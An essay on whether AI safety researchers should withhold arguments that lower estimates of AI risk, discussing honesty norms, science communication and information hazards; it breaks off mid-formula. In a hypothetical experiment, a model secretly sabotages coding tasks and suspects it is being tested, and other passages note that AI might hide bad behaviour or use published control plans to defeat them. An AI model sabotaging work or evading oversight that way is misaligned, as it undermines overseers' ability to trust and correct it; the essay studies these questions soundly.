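Withholding arguments can also damage the withholder's own thinking. Yudkowsky described this danger in *The Bottom Line* (2007), a parable about an auction of two sealed boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Imperfect signs suggest which one. The owner of box B outbids the owner of box A for the services of a clever arguer. The arguer first writes the conclusion, that box B contains the diamond, at the bottom of a sheet of paper. They then fill the space above with signs in favour of B, such as its blue stamp, and leave out every sign in favour of A.

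In Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay "The Bottom Line", an arguer is paid to defend a conclusion and writes it at the bottom of a page before filling in the arguments above. Because the arguer chose the conclusion for money, those arguments don't make it any more likely to be true. Yudkowsky meant this mainly as a warning about one's own reasoning. A researcher who has already decided that people must end up worried about AI chooses arguments the same way, even without being paid to.

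Someone preparing for conversations with companies about to build very powerful AI hoped the companies would slow down to study the risks, but worried that a developer would say a new design avoided the classic dangers. A critic objected that people fear AI because of particular arguments, so if those arguments don't apply to a design, nobody should simply assume it is dangerous. The planner replied that people had often thought a kind of AI was safe and later found new problems with it, and that developers who want to launch a product are good at finding excuses. The critic agreed about the excuses but didn't want safety researchers to make the opposite mistake.

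The planner's reply is a decent argument for suspicion, since it uses past mistakes as evidence. But the critic's comment, which the critic had almost decided not to make, also improved the plan. The planner conceded that a delay might sometimes do harm, for example by letting a less careful competitor catch up, and withdrew the unqualified claim that the conversations should end in a delay.

Yudkowsky's warning doesn't show that everyone who withholds an argument is fooling themselves. A researcher can privately believe the risk is 10% while letting the public go on believing it is 20%. But this is difficult to keep up for years, especially for someone whose friends and colleagues all hear the 20% figure.

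### Being known as someone who withholds

Paul Christiano, one of the relative optimists AI Impacts interviewed, has defended honesty on consequentialist grounds. In *Integrity for consequentialists* (2016), he says he picks the action whose consequences he likes best, while pretending that picking it will cause everyone to know he is the kind of person who picks that option. Breaking a promise then looks much worse, because he has to imagine that the other person knew beforehand that he would break it.

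Under Christiano's rule, a researcher who hides discouraging arguments has to imagine that the student, the donor and the senator all know about it. All three would then take the researcher's warnings less seriously, including the true ones. The rule would therefore forbid many acts that Sidgwick's esoteric morality permits only because they stay secret.

Christiano argues that people have reason to act as if they will be found out, even when they probably won't be. He imagines that Alice has a 50% chance of noticing Bob's bad behaviour in one situation and a 5% chance in another. He expects her to react about ten times as strongly if she catches him in the second, which makes Bob's expected penalty about the same in both. She needs a larger penalty to deter something she seldom catches, and she has seen less of how people behave when they feel safe. The tenfold figure comes from a rough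 argument rather than a measurement, but people do seem to judge a hidden fault more harshly than an open one.

The rule doesn't require anyone to tell everything. Christiano writes that he would probably lie if refusing to answer a question would itself reveal what he wanted to hide. Researchers would lose little trust if they were known to keep quiet about how to make a virus more deadly, but a lot if they were known to keep quiet about reasons not to fund their own field.

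In *Taking integrity literally* (2017), Benjamin Hoffman objects that a rule based on what other people would think gives way to group pressure. He gives the extreme example of a person who hides a Jewish family from the Nazis, and whose neighbours would be appalled to learn what that person was like. Christiano answered that the neighbours would learn only that the person would act subversively if they had drastically different views. Hoffman didn't think it was safe to let Nazis believe even this.

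Hoffman's objection matters for AI safety because a researcher's closest colleagues may be the people who most dislike discouraging arguments. If the researcher imagines being known to all of them as someone who gives the other side useful arguments, following Christiano's rule could mean staying silent. The rule works better if the researcher thinks mainly of the people who would rely on the missing information. Hoffman recommended keeping beliefs separate from wishes. He used to tell friends he would arrive sooner than he did, and his estimates improved when he stopped trying to be on time and asked himself when he would get there.

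Christiano later wrote that he still broadly endorsed the post but was less confident about everything in this area. He had also come to suspect that his attempts to justify integrity purely by its consequences involved some wishful thinking.

### Timelines discussed in private

AI safety researchers have argued about secrecy most directly over timelines. Some preferred to discuss timelines in private, because explaining why advanced AI might come soon could help someone build it. For instance, if a forecast depends on noticing that two technologies would work well together, publishing the reasoning might lead a reader to combine them.

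In an online debate about this practice, one participant listed four costs of having so little good public discussion:

- Safety researchers are more likely to be wrong, and so to do less relevant work.
- People waste effort reconstructing each other's arguments and working out whom to trust.
- Researchers find it harder to build common knowledge (things that everyone knows everyone else knows), which they need in order to coordinate.
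- The field loses credibility with outsiders, including other AI researchers.

The same person pointed out that secrecy is worth less if the secret reasoning may be mistaken, since publishing a mistake reveals nothing useful. They thought mistakes were likely because the future of AI is so hard to predict. The defender of private discussion largely agreed, but thought private discussion was still much better than none.

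All four costs apply when researchers hide discouraging arguments. The first three would hurt the five researchers described earlier, who each silently halved their estimate of the risk. The case for secrecy mostly doesn't apply here, because an argument that alignment is easier than people think seldom reveals how to build a more powerful AI. Exceptions include a reassuring result that depends on a new and commercially valuable training method.

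The critic also proposed a compromise where a researcher publishes a probability distribution over timelines, says roughly how much of it rests on reasons they won't share, and explains the rest. Someone with a sensitive argument could do the same with a risk estimate. Readers would learn that the estimate had fallen to 10%, though they couldn't check the argument behind the drop.

### The campaign against withheld alarm

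The loudest recent demands for candour have come from people who think others in the field hide their fears. Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour were angry at people who privately wanted to stop progress towards AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people at most intellectual work) but publicly praised milder measures. Their main example was responsible scaling policies, in which companies promise to add safeguards as their models become more capable. In 2023 Leahy and Alfour wrote that hiding your beliefs in a way that predictably leads people to believe false things is lying, whatever your intentions.

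They also described a practical harm. When they argued for a halt, people told them that most of the safety community disagreed, although many of its members supported one in private. Each person who stayed quiet made it harder for the next to speak.

The most popular reply on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to the word "lying", since most people would call this misleading or a lie by omission. It also defended asking for a second-best policy. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, provided they don't hide their preference for $20. This seems right, so the dispute should be about whether campaigners mislead people into thinking a demand is everything they want, rather than about which demand they choose.

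Nate Soares's argument in MIRI's *A case for courage* is more about what works. He and Yudkowsky asked about seven national security professionals to endorse their bluntly worded book. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Soares acknowledged that few of the celebrities they emailed replied, and that most elected officials and people who work in AI declined to comment. He also described a friend who had helped draft SB 1047, a failed California AI safety bill. The friend had thought the bill slightly too controversial, while Soares thought it too timid. The endorsements surprised the friend, who still wasn't sure that a bolder bill would have done better at the time. The evidence suggests that some influential people will listen to a frank warning, but it comes from people who agreed to comment on a book.

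If blunt warnings win support, as Soares's evidence suggests, campaigners have a strategic reason to be blunt about danger, but the evidence gives them little reason to share good news. A discouraging argument by definition lowers support, so a campaigner who values candour only for its results could praise courage and still withhold the argument.

The other reasons do apply equally. A researcher who lets a donor keep believing 20% predictably leads the donor to believe something false, which is Leahy and Alfour's test. People who privately think the risk is lower than their colleagues say will also feel alone if everyone like them keeps quiet. Leahy and Alfour said you should be honest even if you think honesty increases the chance of doom. They expected honesty to help in the end, but their answer leaves no exception for reassuring beliefs.

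Soares offered a test that guards against both understating and exaggerating the danger. He asked speakers whether they had plainly named the key issue and said how dire they thought it was, which he distinguished from causing as much concern as possible. One commenter who doesn't believe that building superintelligence would kill everyone agreed with much of this, and suggested that people with milder views could state them just as firmly, for example by saying that the threat is real and society should do more about it. Another commenter corrected Soares's claim that hardly anyone who has studied the issue thinks the danger is really small, naming a well-known sceptic who had put the chance of doom at around 1%.

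### Answering sceptics in public

Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, is worried about its risks and debates them openly. His *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024) replies to thirteen groups of people who disagree with him. Some think human-level AI is impossible or decades away, some expect it to be kind, and others think treaties will fail or that it is too late to regulate.

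Bengio rejects the comparison of concern about AI to Pascal's wager, in which a tiny chance of an infinite loss overrides everything else. He argues that the chance isn't tiny in AI's case, citing a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5% probability to extinction-level harm. He grants that treaties are difficult, that most of the scientific principles needed for human-level AI may already be known, and that releasing AI models openly may still have helped safety more than it has harmed it.

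Bengio holds reassuring arguments to a higher standard, as defenders of withholding recommend. Because the stakes are so high, he wants very strong evidence before anyone concludes that there is nothing to worry about. But he applies this standard to what people should believe and explains it to his readers, who can see the argument and decide whether he is too strict. This approach provides most of the benefit of caution without hiding anything.

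Mill thought people should hear objections from those who actually believe them, since an opponent's summary is rarely as persuasive. He would have wanted more than Bengio's essay, which gives most of the sceptics a few sentences before answering them. Bengio has also debated the sceptic Yann LeCun many times, which comes closer to what Mill wanted.

Other people have pressed Bengio himself to stop talking about catastrophic risks because the subject would draw attention away from the harm that AI already does to human rights. He refused, comparing the request to asking people not to discuss climate change in case it distracts from child labour. He added that he would have understood better if they had a strong argument that catastrophe was impossible. A safety researcher who accepts Bengio's refusal can hardly ask sceptics to withhold reassuring arguments because they distract from the risk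 of extinction.

### Who can afford to speak

The best objection to open debate is that it favours whoever can pay for more speech. Bengio writes that, by some estimates, quadrillions of dollars are at stake in advanced AI, and that technology lobbies have already blocked or weakened proposed laws in many countries.

Mill can't easily dismiss this objection. He called it idle sentimentality to think that truth has any natural power to defeat persecution, and he thought a debate could be fair only if both sides had equally talented and energetic advocates. He also thought free discussion often makes partisans more extreme. He expected calmer bystanders to benefit, but a bystander who hears one side a hundred times and the other once may not benefit much.

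Mill thought that when a debate is unequal, whichever opinion is in the minority at that time and place should get extra encouragement. In a legislature full of company lobbyists, the minority opinion may well be that AI is dangerous, and governments or donors could pay for more people to argue it. At a safety conference, almost everyone is already worried, so the neglected opinion is the reassuring one. If a researcher withholds a reassuring argument there, the colleagues who could have tested it may first hear it from a lobbyist.

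## The view that researchers may choose emphasis but may not mislead

Most scientists probably follow a rule between withholding and publishing everything. They tell each audience what matters most to it and omit the rest, but try not to leave anyone with a false belief. Although this rule is easy to accept, it is hard to apply, and the best-known attempt to explain why caused its author trouble for the rest of his life.

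### Schneider's double ethical bind

In an interview in the October 1989 issue of Discover magazine, the climatologist Stephen Schneider said that scientists promise to tell the whole truth, including every doubt and caveat. But as human beings, he said, they also want to reduce the risk of disastrous climate change, and for that they need public support and a lot of media coverage. So they have to offer scary scenarios, simplify, and "make little mention of any doubts we might have". Schneider called this a "double ethical bind" that no formula could solve. He said each scientist had to find the right balance between being effective and being honest, and he hoped that meant being both.

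Critics usually left out that last sentence. The blog ClimateSight compared the original with a version from a Detroit News editorial, which had also cut the promise to include doubts, the wish to prevent a disaster and the phrase "double ethical bind". The shortened version read like a plan to frighten people. Schneider told the blogger by email that it was "a major misquote", but by then a search for it returned thousands of results. Even *Climate scientists behaving badly?*, a post on the Uehiro Centre's ethics blog at Oxford, presented the line about scary scenarios as Schneider's recommendation to other scientists.

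The economist Julian Simon went further in the March 1996 issue of APS News, the newsletter of the American Physical Society. He quoted Schneider as saying that scientists "should consider stretching the truth", which Schneider had never said. Simon told the editor about the mistake after the issue was printed. Schneider replied in the same newsletter that he had been complaining about sound bites, which leave no time to cover either all the caveats or all the plausible threats.

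His remedies were for scientists to use metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and to write at several lengths, from editorials to books, so that anyone who wants the caveats can find them. He also urged them to tell audiences that what can happen and how likely it is are scientific questions, but that what to do about it is a choice about values.

Several of ClimateSight's readers thought the full quotation nearly as bad as the short one, because Schneider still said that scientists "have to" play down their doubts. One pointed out that people trust scientists because they expect them to follow the ethics of science, not because they care about scientists' political goals. Their reading of the words is fair, but Schneider does seem to have meant his explanation. *Stephen Schneider and the 'Double Ethical Bind' of Climate Change* (Curry, 2011) reprints part of a television discussion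 from shortly before Schneider's death. A man in the audience complained that he had never heard a climate scientist tell the doomsayers to calm down. Schneider answered that he had been doing this for 40 years, and that leaving out the better cases would be as irresponsible as leaving out the worst ones. He added that he wouldn't take a 10% risk with the planet's life support system, and that he always presented this as his own value judgment. The AI researcher whose estimate fell to 10% could say the same about AI risk.

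Curry, a climate scientist who often challenges the field's consensus, also quotes at length from a paper about Schneider by Chris Russill. Russill drew seven lessons from Schneider's work. For example, scientists should explain how they reach their conclusions instead of just stating them, and should say how confident they are and how much of that confidence is subjective. But he judged the double bind to be a "coping strategy for difficult circumstances". Schneider taught scientists to fit in with journalists' habits, and said less about how to change those habits or how scientists should behave as one voice among many. Curry added that the bind arises only for scientists who want to influence policy, not for those who just explain their latest finding. Many AI safety researchers do want to influence policy, so they would still face it.

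Scientists could also feel pressure to sound less worried than they are. On RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, Gavin Schmidt described a "reverse double ethical bind", in which scientists play down the worst cases because they think the public will act only if it has hope. An AI researcher who hides an argument that alignment is hopeless would be doing the same. Schmidt raised the idea mainly to question it. The bind would require scientists to agree that playing down the danger motivates people, even though they would lose credibility if anyone found out, and to fake hope they didn't feel. The truth would also have to be demotivating. He found little evidence for any of this. He also thought that scientists can't predict the effects of their public statements well enough to make such tactics worth trying, an objection that applies equally to using scary scenarios.

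### Rules for choosing what to stress

Keohane, Lane and Oppenheimer (2014), in *The ethics of scientific communication under uncertainty*, wanted scientists to make these choices on principle rather than case by case. They proposed five principles: honesty, precision, relevance to the audience, openness about the process, and a statement of uncertainty about the conclusions. Some of these matter in themselves and others are only means to an end, so scientists may trade them off against each other. The paper treats honesty as intrinsic to science. On this view, a researcher briefing a minister may round off a number to make the briefing more useful, but may not give a false impression to make it more persuasive.

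Their main case involved no false statement. When the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, published its Fourth Assessment in 2007, nobody knew how fast the ice sheets of Greenland and West Antarctica might break up. The panel's projections of sea level rise were therefore incomplete, and some readers may have underestimated the danger. AI researchers can easily make the same mistake in a reassuring paper if they report how seldom today's models misbehave but don't mention more capable systems, which they can't yet measure.

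Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a rule for individuals in *Meta-Honesty* (2018). He had long followed what he called the wizard's code, after a fantasy novel in which wizards may withhold the truth but never say anything false. He came to think this was a weak basis for honesty, because he would certainly lie to the Gestapo about Jews in his attic. He also couldn't always answer "I can neither confirm nor deny that". A navy can say this when asked which submarines carry nuclear weapons, but nobody can say it every time a friend asks what they did last night.

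Under Yudkowsky's new rule, you should lie only when an unusually honest person would, and if someone sincerely asks when you would lie or mislead, you should answer with complete honesty. He stressed that admitting when you would lie doesn't by itself make lying acceptable. You should be willing to defend every exception in public. He also worried that the idea was too subtle for most people to use and asked readers to tell him if it went wrong.

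Under this rule, a donor could ask a safety researcher, "If you found a good argument that my money was doing nothing, would you tell me?" A researcher who plans to keep quiet couldn't say yes. Meta-honesty therefore permits only the kinds of withholding that the researcher can describe openly. Like Christiano's rule, it allows silence about dangerous technical results much more easily than silence about reasons not to donate.

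Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, was more concerned with which true messages do good. In *Spreading messages to help with the most important century* (2023), he imagines telling a friend that AI could soon be extremely powerful and that building it carelessly could be dangerous. The friend grasps only the first point, which is easier to understand, and rushes off to help the right country build powerful AI first. Karnofsky wrote that he had seen something like this happen several times, so he didn't want people to spread the first point without the second.

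Karnofsky was also wary of vague warnings that AI is dangerous. Someone who poorly understands why may later hear that one danger is smaller than they thought and conclude that developers can proceed at full speed. If this is right, the harm a discouraging argument does depends partly on how badly people had explained the danger. Karnofsky wanted listeners to understand the subject well enough to hold a reasonable position in a detailed discussion, and especially to know that good test results can be misleading, because training might teach an AI to hide bad behaviour rather than stop it. A legislator who knows this can ask the right questions about a reassuring result.

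Karnofsky disclosed his own tactics in a footnote. He had called his series "The Most Important Century" partly because such a long period would be less exciting to the people he worried about, and he accepted podcast invitations but didn't seek them out. His selection of messages still leans one way, since none of the messages he most wanted to spread is a warning that evidence of danger can mislead people too.

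In *The Precipice* (2020), a book on existential risk, the philosopher Toby Ord advises people not to exaggerate the risks. Few safety researchers would disagree, but a researcher can exaggerate without inventing anything, for example by quoting an old estimate of 20% after concluding that the risk is lower.

### John's argument against openness

So far everyone has agreed that scientists should at least be honest. The philosopher Stephen John (2018), in *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication*, denies that scientists have any basic duty to be sincere, honest, open or transparent. He argues roughly as follows:

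1. Most people can't check a scientific claim themselves. They accept it because they think that scientific institutions let through only claims that meet scientific standards, and that claims which meet those standards deserve belief.
2. Many people have a false picture of how good science works. They may think, for example, that good scientists never cling stubbornly to a theory, or that uncertainty is a sign of incompetence.
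3. When these people see how scientists really work, they may decide that the institutions have failed, even if the institutions are working well.
4. They then reject claims that they ought to accept, and companies that profit from doubt can encourage them.
5. Scientists should therefore try to bring people to well-founded beliefs, even if this sometimes means hiding complications or sounding more precise than the evidence allows.

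John's main example is the 2009 "Climategate" affair, in which thousands of people read leaked emails between climate scientists. One scientist had written about using a "trick" to "hide the decline". On closer inspection the emails showed nothing like fraud, but they looked terrible to readers who didn't know how scientists talk in private. John calls his alternative "well-leading", the benevolent counterpart of misleading. For example, a shepherd who sees one wolf might shout that there is a pack, because the villagers won't come for one. The villagers then correctly believe that the sheep are in danger and save them.

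John thinks sincerity is also irrelevant. In his view, a spokesperson for a scientific panel may announce a consensus that they privately doubt, and a scientist shouldn't announce a private belief that nobody has reviewed. But he says scientists shouldn't engage in "wishful speaking", or spreading poorly supported claims to serve some goal other than knowledge.

Moore (2018), in *Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust*, replied that this reminded him of a 1961 survey in which 90% of American doctors said they would choose not to tell patients they had cancer. He conceded that experts often behave as John recommends. The economist Dani Rodrik has described colleagues who disagree about trade agreements in seminars but leave out the caveats in public, to avoid giving ammunition to "the barbarians". Moore's main objection is that well-leading can't work once the audience knows about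 it. It also depends on the audience's existing trust, so it is no use to experts under suspicion. In the Climategate emails, scientists had discussed how to get around requests for information, which made the discovery of the emails worse.

Moore also doubted that ordinary people judge experts on their own. They rely on journalists, elected representatives and campaign groups, who can learn enough to tell a normal private argument from a scandal. Outsiders sometimes improve the science, as AIDS activists may have done when they challenged how researchers ran clinical trials. Distrust can also be useful if it leads to inquiries and safeguards that make experts more trustworthy.

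The philosopher and former journalist Carrie Figdor thinks John's account of how people learn is missing a step (*Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication*, 2023). People must also rank scientific institutions above the other sources that compete for their attention. Scientists could once take this for granted, but now they have to earn it, and one way is to treat the public with respect by being open. John objects to wishful speaking because it treats people's beliefs as a mere means to an end, and Figdor replies that the shepherd who invents a pack of wolves does the same.

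Kelsall (2020), in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, adds that experts with public authority hold a position of trust, which gives them strong duties to be open and honest. John may still be right that openness has drawbacks. *Lying increases trust in science* accepts that being open about bad news lowers trust, but recommends teaching people that science is fallible.

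The statistician Keith O'Rourke (2018), in *To better enable others to avoid being misled when trying to learn*, thought that John's account might suit settled findings, which experts only have to pass on, but not open-ended research, in which people need to understand the reasoning and not just hear that experts agree. This problem matters most for AI because nobody has settled how likely an AI catastrophe is, and no institution filters forecasts of it as the IPCC filters claims about the climate. An AI researcher who hides complications therefore isn't leading people towards an established truth.

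Even if John is right, his argument gives little support to researchers who want to withhold discouraging arguments. Well-leading is supposed to bring the public closer to what the evidence supports. If the evidence now supports 10%, letting a senator keep believing 20% leaves the senator further from that, and doing it to save a bill looks very much like wishful speaking. John's point about unreviewed beliefs helps these researchers more, since it gives them a reason to ask colleagues to check a new argument before telling the senator. But this justifies only a delay of a few weeks or months while colleagues check it.

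### One result, three audiences

Suppose a team tests a new method of training AI models by setting 2,000 coding tasks in which a model could secretly sabotage the work. A model trained the old way sabotages 120 tasks (6%), and a model trained the new way sabotages 4 (0.2%). This is very good news, but the new model remarks in about a third of the tasks that it might be in a test, and the team has tried the method only on models whose work people can still check. The lead researcher's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe falls from 20% to 15%.

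In a paper for a technical journal, the researcher reports all the counts, describes the tasks, and compares the results with and without the remarks about testing. The researcher also states that the data fit a true sabotage rate of anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.5%. The researcher can leave out the 15% forecast of catastrophe, because the journal's readers don't expect one and have what they need to make their own.

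A legislator deciding whether to require independent safety tests has time for one paragraph, which might read: "A new training method cut sabotage in laboratory tests from 6% to 0.2%. The model often suspected a test, so it may behave worse in real use, and nobody knows if the method will work on systems more capable than people. The lead researcher now puts the chance of catastrophe at 15%, down from 20%, and still supports independent testing."

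The researcher could also write that an AI model sabotaged its work in 6% of tests. This is true and would probably help the bill. But the legislator would assume the figure reflected the best available method and conclude that nobody had found a remedy. A company lobbyist could mislead the same legislator by quoting the 0.2% figure without mentioning that the model often suspected it was being tested.

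In a radio interview, the researcher may have 20 seconds. They could follow Schneider's advice about metaphors and say, "We've found a way of training AI that almost stopped it sabotaging its work in our tests. But it's a bit like a driving test. People drive more carefully with an examiner in the car." Listeners get both the good news and the main reason to doubt it, without any figures.

The presenter might then ask whether the researcher is less worried than before. An honest answer would be, "Yes, a bit, but I still want independent testing." The researcher could truthfully say "I'm still very worried" instead, but most listeners would take that as a no.

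### When leaving something out deceives

All three versions leave out something true. An omission becomes deceptive when the audience would reasonably infer something false from what remains, the false belief matters to a decision they face, and the speaker could have foreseen this. Telling the legislator only about the 6% meets all three conditions, but leaving the 2,000 tasks out of the radio version doesn't. One practical test is to imagine the legislator reading the journal paper a year later. They should find more detail than the briefing gave, but they shouldn't feel tricked.

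What people may reasonably infer also depends on the role they think the speaker has. Jurors don't assume that a defence lawyer has mentioned all the evidence of guilt, but senators tend to assume that a scientist giving expert advice has mentioned the main evidence on both sides. A researcher who campaigns openly for a law can therefore be more selective than one who advises a committee as a neutral expert, although neither may mislead the committee. Researchers who want to be trusted as neutral experts while selecting evidence as advocates do are deceiving people about their role.

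It is sometimes hard to judge whether a selection of facts is misleading. The philosopher Adam Briggle discusses an example in *Fear Mongering & Fact Mongering* (2018). His former teacher Roger Pielke Jr., a climate policy analyst, had written a newspaper article about "good news" on natural disasters. Disasters killed fewer people than 50 years earlier and cost less as a share of the world economy, and Pielke found little evidence that climate change had made the weather more extreme. Briggle could find no factual error. But Pielke cited the IPCC without mentioning its prominent statement that warming is unequivocal, and Briggle wondered when a reasonable argument becomes cherry-picking. In 2017, Pielke gave a congressional committee a similar message and then suggested a modest carbon tax, which the members laughed off.

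Pielke's article probably passes the test, because Pielke wrote in it that carbon dioxide has warmed the planet and might yet affect extreme weather. A careful reader would not infer that climate change is harmless. The committee's reaction was a different problem, since its members heard about the tax and didn't want it. A safety researcher who reports a reassuring result along with its limits has likewise done their duty, even if some listeners ignore the limits.

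Speakers are poor judges of their own omissions. In *Meta-Honesty*, Yudkowsky cites seven experiments on well-meant deception, with 3,883 participants. Communicators often thought that leaving something out was more ethical than telling a kind lie, while recipients often thought the opposite. Communicators paid more attention to their own guilt, and recipients to whether the deception had helped or harmed them. Zack Davis argues in *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases* (2019) that language is so ambiguous that avoiding literal falsehoods achieves less than it seems to. A researcher who is unsure about a briefing could show it to a colleague who opposes the bill and ask what they would believe after reading it.

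Researchers also have to consider what they said before they changed their minds. Someone who has never given the senator an estimate can keep quiet about a new one without contradicting anything. But if a researcher told the senator last year that the risk was 20%, the senator may still be repeating that number and will reasonably expect to hear if it changes. The researcher can correct it without explaining the whole argument, by saying, "I now think it's closer to 10%, and I still support the bill."

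## Whether a discouraging argument is an information hazard, and who may decide

Anyone who wants a colleague to withhold a discouraging argument can call it an information hazard, or "infohazard". Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who introduced the term, applied it to much more than the recipes for viruses and bombs that it brings to mind.

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and may cause harm or help somebody to cause it. The harm can be as small as a spoiled football replay. Bostrom's father liked to watch replays without knowing the score, but Bostrom's grandfather, who had watched the matches live, could never resist dropping hints.

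Convergence Analysis' *What are information hazards?* and the discussion under it use the term to mean a risk of some harm. The term doesn't imply that the information does more harm than good, so a discouraging argument can be an information hazard and still be well worth publishing.

### What Bostrom's categories cover

Bostrom's definition covers only true information, so it excludes much of what defenders of withholding fear. In the earlier formula for unequal stakes, the loss *L* occurs only if the discouraging argument is wrong and people believe it. Under the definition, a mistaken argument that reassures a senator isn't an information hazard. An experimental finding is more likely to be one. A report that a model sabotaged only 4 of 2,000 tasks can be true and still lead the senator to conclude wrongly that AI is safe.

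Bostrom calls this kind of trouble an ideological hazard, in which accurate information misleads people because of other things they believe. His example is Bob, who thinks he must obey everything in a certain scripture. If Bob learns that it tells him to drink sea water, this accurate information will hurt him. The student who hears that the risk of an AI catastrophe has halved, and concludes that it is zero, is similarly misled. Bostrom suggested that when partial information does the damage, the best remedy may be more information. Many discouraging arguments fit this category well, but that is mostly a reason to explain them better rather than withhold them.

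Another risk, which Bostrom called a "norm hazard", is that information will undermine a norm by changing what people expect of one another. Citizens of an honest country, for example, are honest partly because they expect others to be. Olle Häggström's worry that pessimism about cooperation over AI could be self-fulfilling concerns this kind of hazard. A technical argument that alignment is easier than people think doesn't usually pose this risk.

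Bostrom also described how a group can go wrong when its members see what others do but not why. In his example, rock fans driving to the Glastonbury festival reach a junction with damaged signs, and each driver has a two-thirds chance of remembering the way. If the first two cars both turn the wrong way, a 1 in 9 chance, everyone behind follows them and the organisers cancel the festival. In thick fog, where nobody could see the cars ahead, about two thirds of the fans would have arrived. Something similar could happen if a few well-known researchers quietly left alignment work and others followed. If they published their reasons, the others could check them, so in this case withholding the reasons is more dangerous than publishing them.

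An unveiling hazard is information that weakens support for a policy by revealing who will need it. Rich people, for example, may vote for a welfare state only while they think their own grandchildren could end up poor. An argument that advanced AI is at least fifty years away might have a similar effect on an 80-year-old voter, who would learn that the danger will fall entirely on other people. But discouraging arguments are rarely unveiling hazards, because most of them lower the estimated risk for everyone, and human extinction would affect them all.

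A recognition hazard is the risk that information will end a polite pretence by openly stating what everyone already knows. Bostrom's example is two gentlemen in a small room, one of whom has broken wind. Suppose everyone at a safety organisation privately thinks its main research plan is hopeless and suspects that the others agree. A memo saying so would end the pretence and might cause the organisation to close. That is a recognition hazard, but preserving a polite pretence is a poor reason for donors to keep funding the plan. The category doesn't fit the five researchers who each silently halved their estimate of the risk, because none of them knew what the others thought.

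People who read a convincing argument that alignment is impossible may feel miserable, which is a disappointment hazard. Bostrom imagined a dying mother whose only son has been killed in a distant war. If the letter telling her arrives late, she dies in peace. But he noted that she might need the news to change her will, and that hiding bad news might erode trust. Students and donors have many more decisions ahead of them than she does. Defenders of withholding worry more that students and donors would stop working or giving than that they would be miserable.

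A discouraging argument most closely fits the category Bostrom called a de-biasing hazard. He thought that society may benefit when inventors and young academics overestimate their chances of success, because everyone else shares in what those who succeed discover. Information that corrects this optimism could therefore do harm. An honest estimate of how little one more alignment researcher is likely to achieve might have that effect. The comparison is uncomfortable, though, because the young researcher bears the harm of the mistake while other people get most of the benefit.

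Bostrom catalogued these harms without trying to estimate how common or serious they are, or to weigh them against the benefits of information. He thought that in many cases the best response is to ignore the hazard. He also warned that clumsy attempts to suppress discussion often backfire. Peter Wright's *Spycatcher*, which Bostrom considered rather dull, became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. If safety researchers tried to suppress an argument for optimism, a company lobbyist would gladly tell a committee about it.

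Withholding arguments also creates hazards. Researchers who allow themselves convenient exceptions to truthful reporting may weaken the general habit of it. Bostrom thought this norm hazard was perhaps the strongest reason for an uncompromising commitment to free inquiry, although he didn't say whether he favoured one. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) listed worries about information hazards, along with false alarms and party politics, among the things that could stop people from discussing existential risk properly. They wanted someone to track whether AI researchers feel comfortable stating their views honestly.

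### How arguments differ from dangerous recipes

The standard example of an information hazard is the genome of a deadly virus. Bostrom pointed out that the genomes of Ebola, smallpox and the 1918 flu were already public, while machines for making DNA were becoming better and easier to get. One reader in a million who misuses the data may be enough to cause the harm, and nothing the other readers write can make the data useless.

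Some alignment researchers think about AI research in the same way. In 2024 one of them asked colleagues to stop publishing nearly all their ideas about AI, even ideas for understanding how models work. The researcher argued that a superintelligence that shares human goals is harder to build than one that doesn't, and that people who work on AI without worrying about its goals far outnumber those who do worry, so a published insight will usually help the first group more. The researcher advised colleagues who had nobody to tell privately to keep their ideas to themselves, or to stop thinking about AI if they found that too hard.

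Other researchers replied that really useful ideas are much rarer than this plea assumed, that AI developers ignore most ideas without strong experimental evidence, and that people can't think well about alignment if they are afraid to talk about it. Yet the plea also asked for posts that would convince AI developers that their alignment plans won't work, and many alignment researchers would find such posts discouraging.

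Any harm a discouraging argument does comes from convincing people to change their plans, and they may be right to change them. Most of them want what the researcher withholding the argument wants, which is for AI not to kill everyone. One convinced reader in a million seldom makes a difference, unless that reader controls a large budget. If the argument is wrong, somebody can answer it.

This difference matters, but it doesn't quite settle the question, because people with true beliefs can still harm others. An AI company might be willing to release a powerful new model if it thinks the chance of catastrophe is below 10%, although the public would want it to wait until the chance was below 1%. If a sound argument lowers everyone's estimate from 20% to 5%, the company will release the model and expose everyone else to a 5% risk that two more years of work might have cut to 1%. Publishing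 the argument would then have made people less safe, even though the company understood it perfectly.

Cases like this are the best reason to call some discouraging arguments information hazards. Even here, withholding the argument may not help much, because the company employs many researchers with a strong interest in finding it. If they find it first, the regulator may be the only one who doesn't know about it. A regulator who knows about it can say publicly that 5% is still far too high.

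Withholding a discouraging argument should require more justification than withholding a virus's genome, where it is enough that someone might make the virus. People who want the argument withheld should be able to name the mistake that readers would make, or the people who would do harm without making any mistake because their interests differ so much from the public's. A drop in the number of students applying for safety jobs is not enough.

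Two other proposals for silence concern AI readers. Stenseke (2025), in *Counter-productivity and suspicion*, argues that a misaligned AI could use published plans for controlling it to defeat them, and that open discussion might make humanity look threatening to it, but reaches no firm conclusion on whether people should stop talking. Other people worry that models trained on predictions of AI misbehaviour may learn that behaviour. One researcher who takes this seriously would rather change the training than ask pessimists to be quiet. Neither worry gives much reason to hide good news. If models do imitate what they read about AI, essays explaining why AI will probably behave well might help.

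### When any one person can publish, or object

Several people may come across the same argument and disagree about whether to publish it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains what goes wrong when any one of them can publish it without the others' agreement.

Suppose that ten researchers have each found the same discouraging argument, and that publishing it really would do more harm than good. All ten mean well, and each has only a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them keep quiet is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, which leaves a 65% chance that somebody publishes. In general, if *N* people each have a probability *p* of making the mistake, the chance that at least one of them makes it is

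1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

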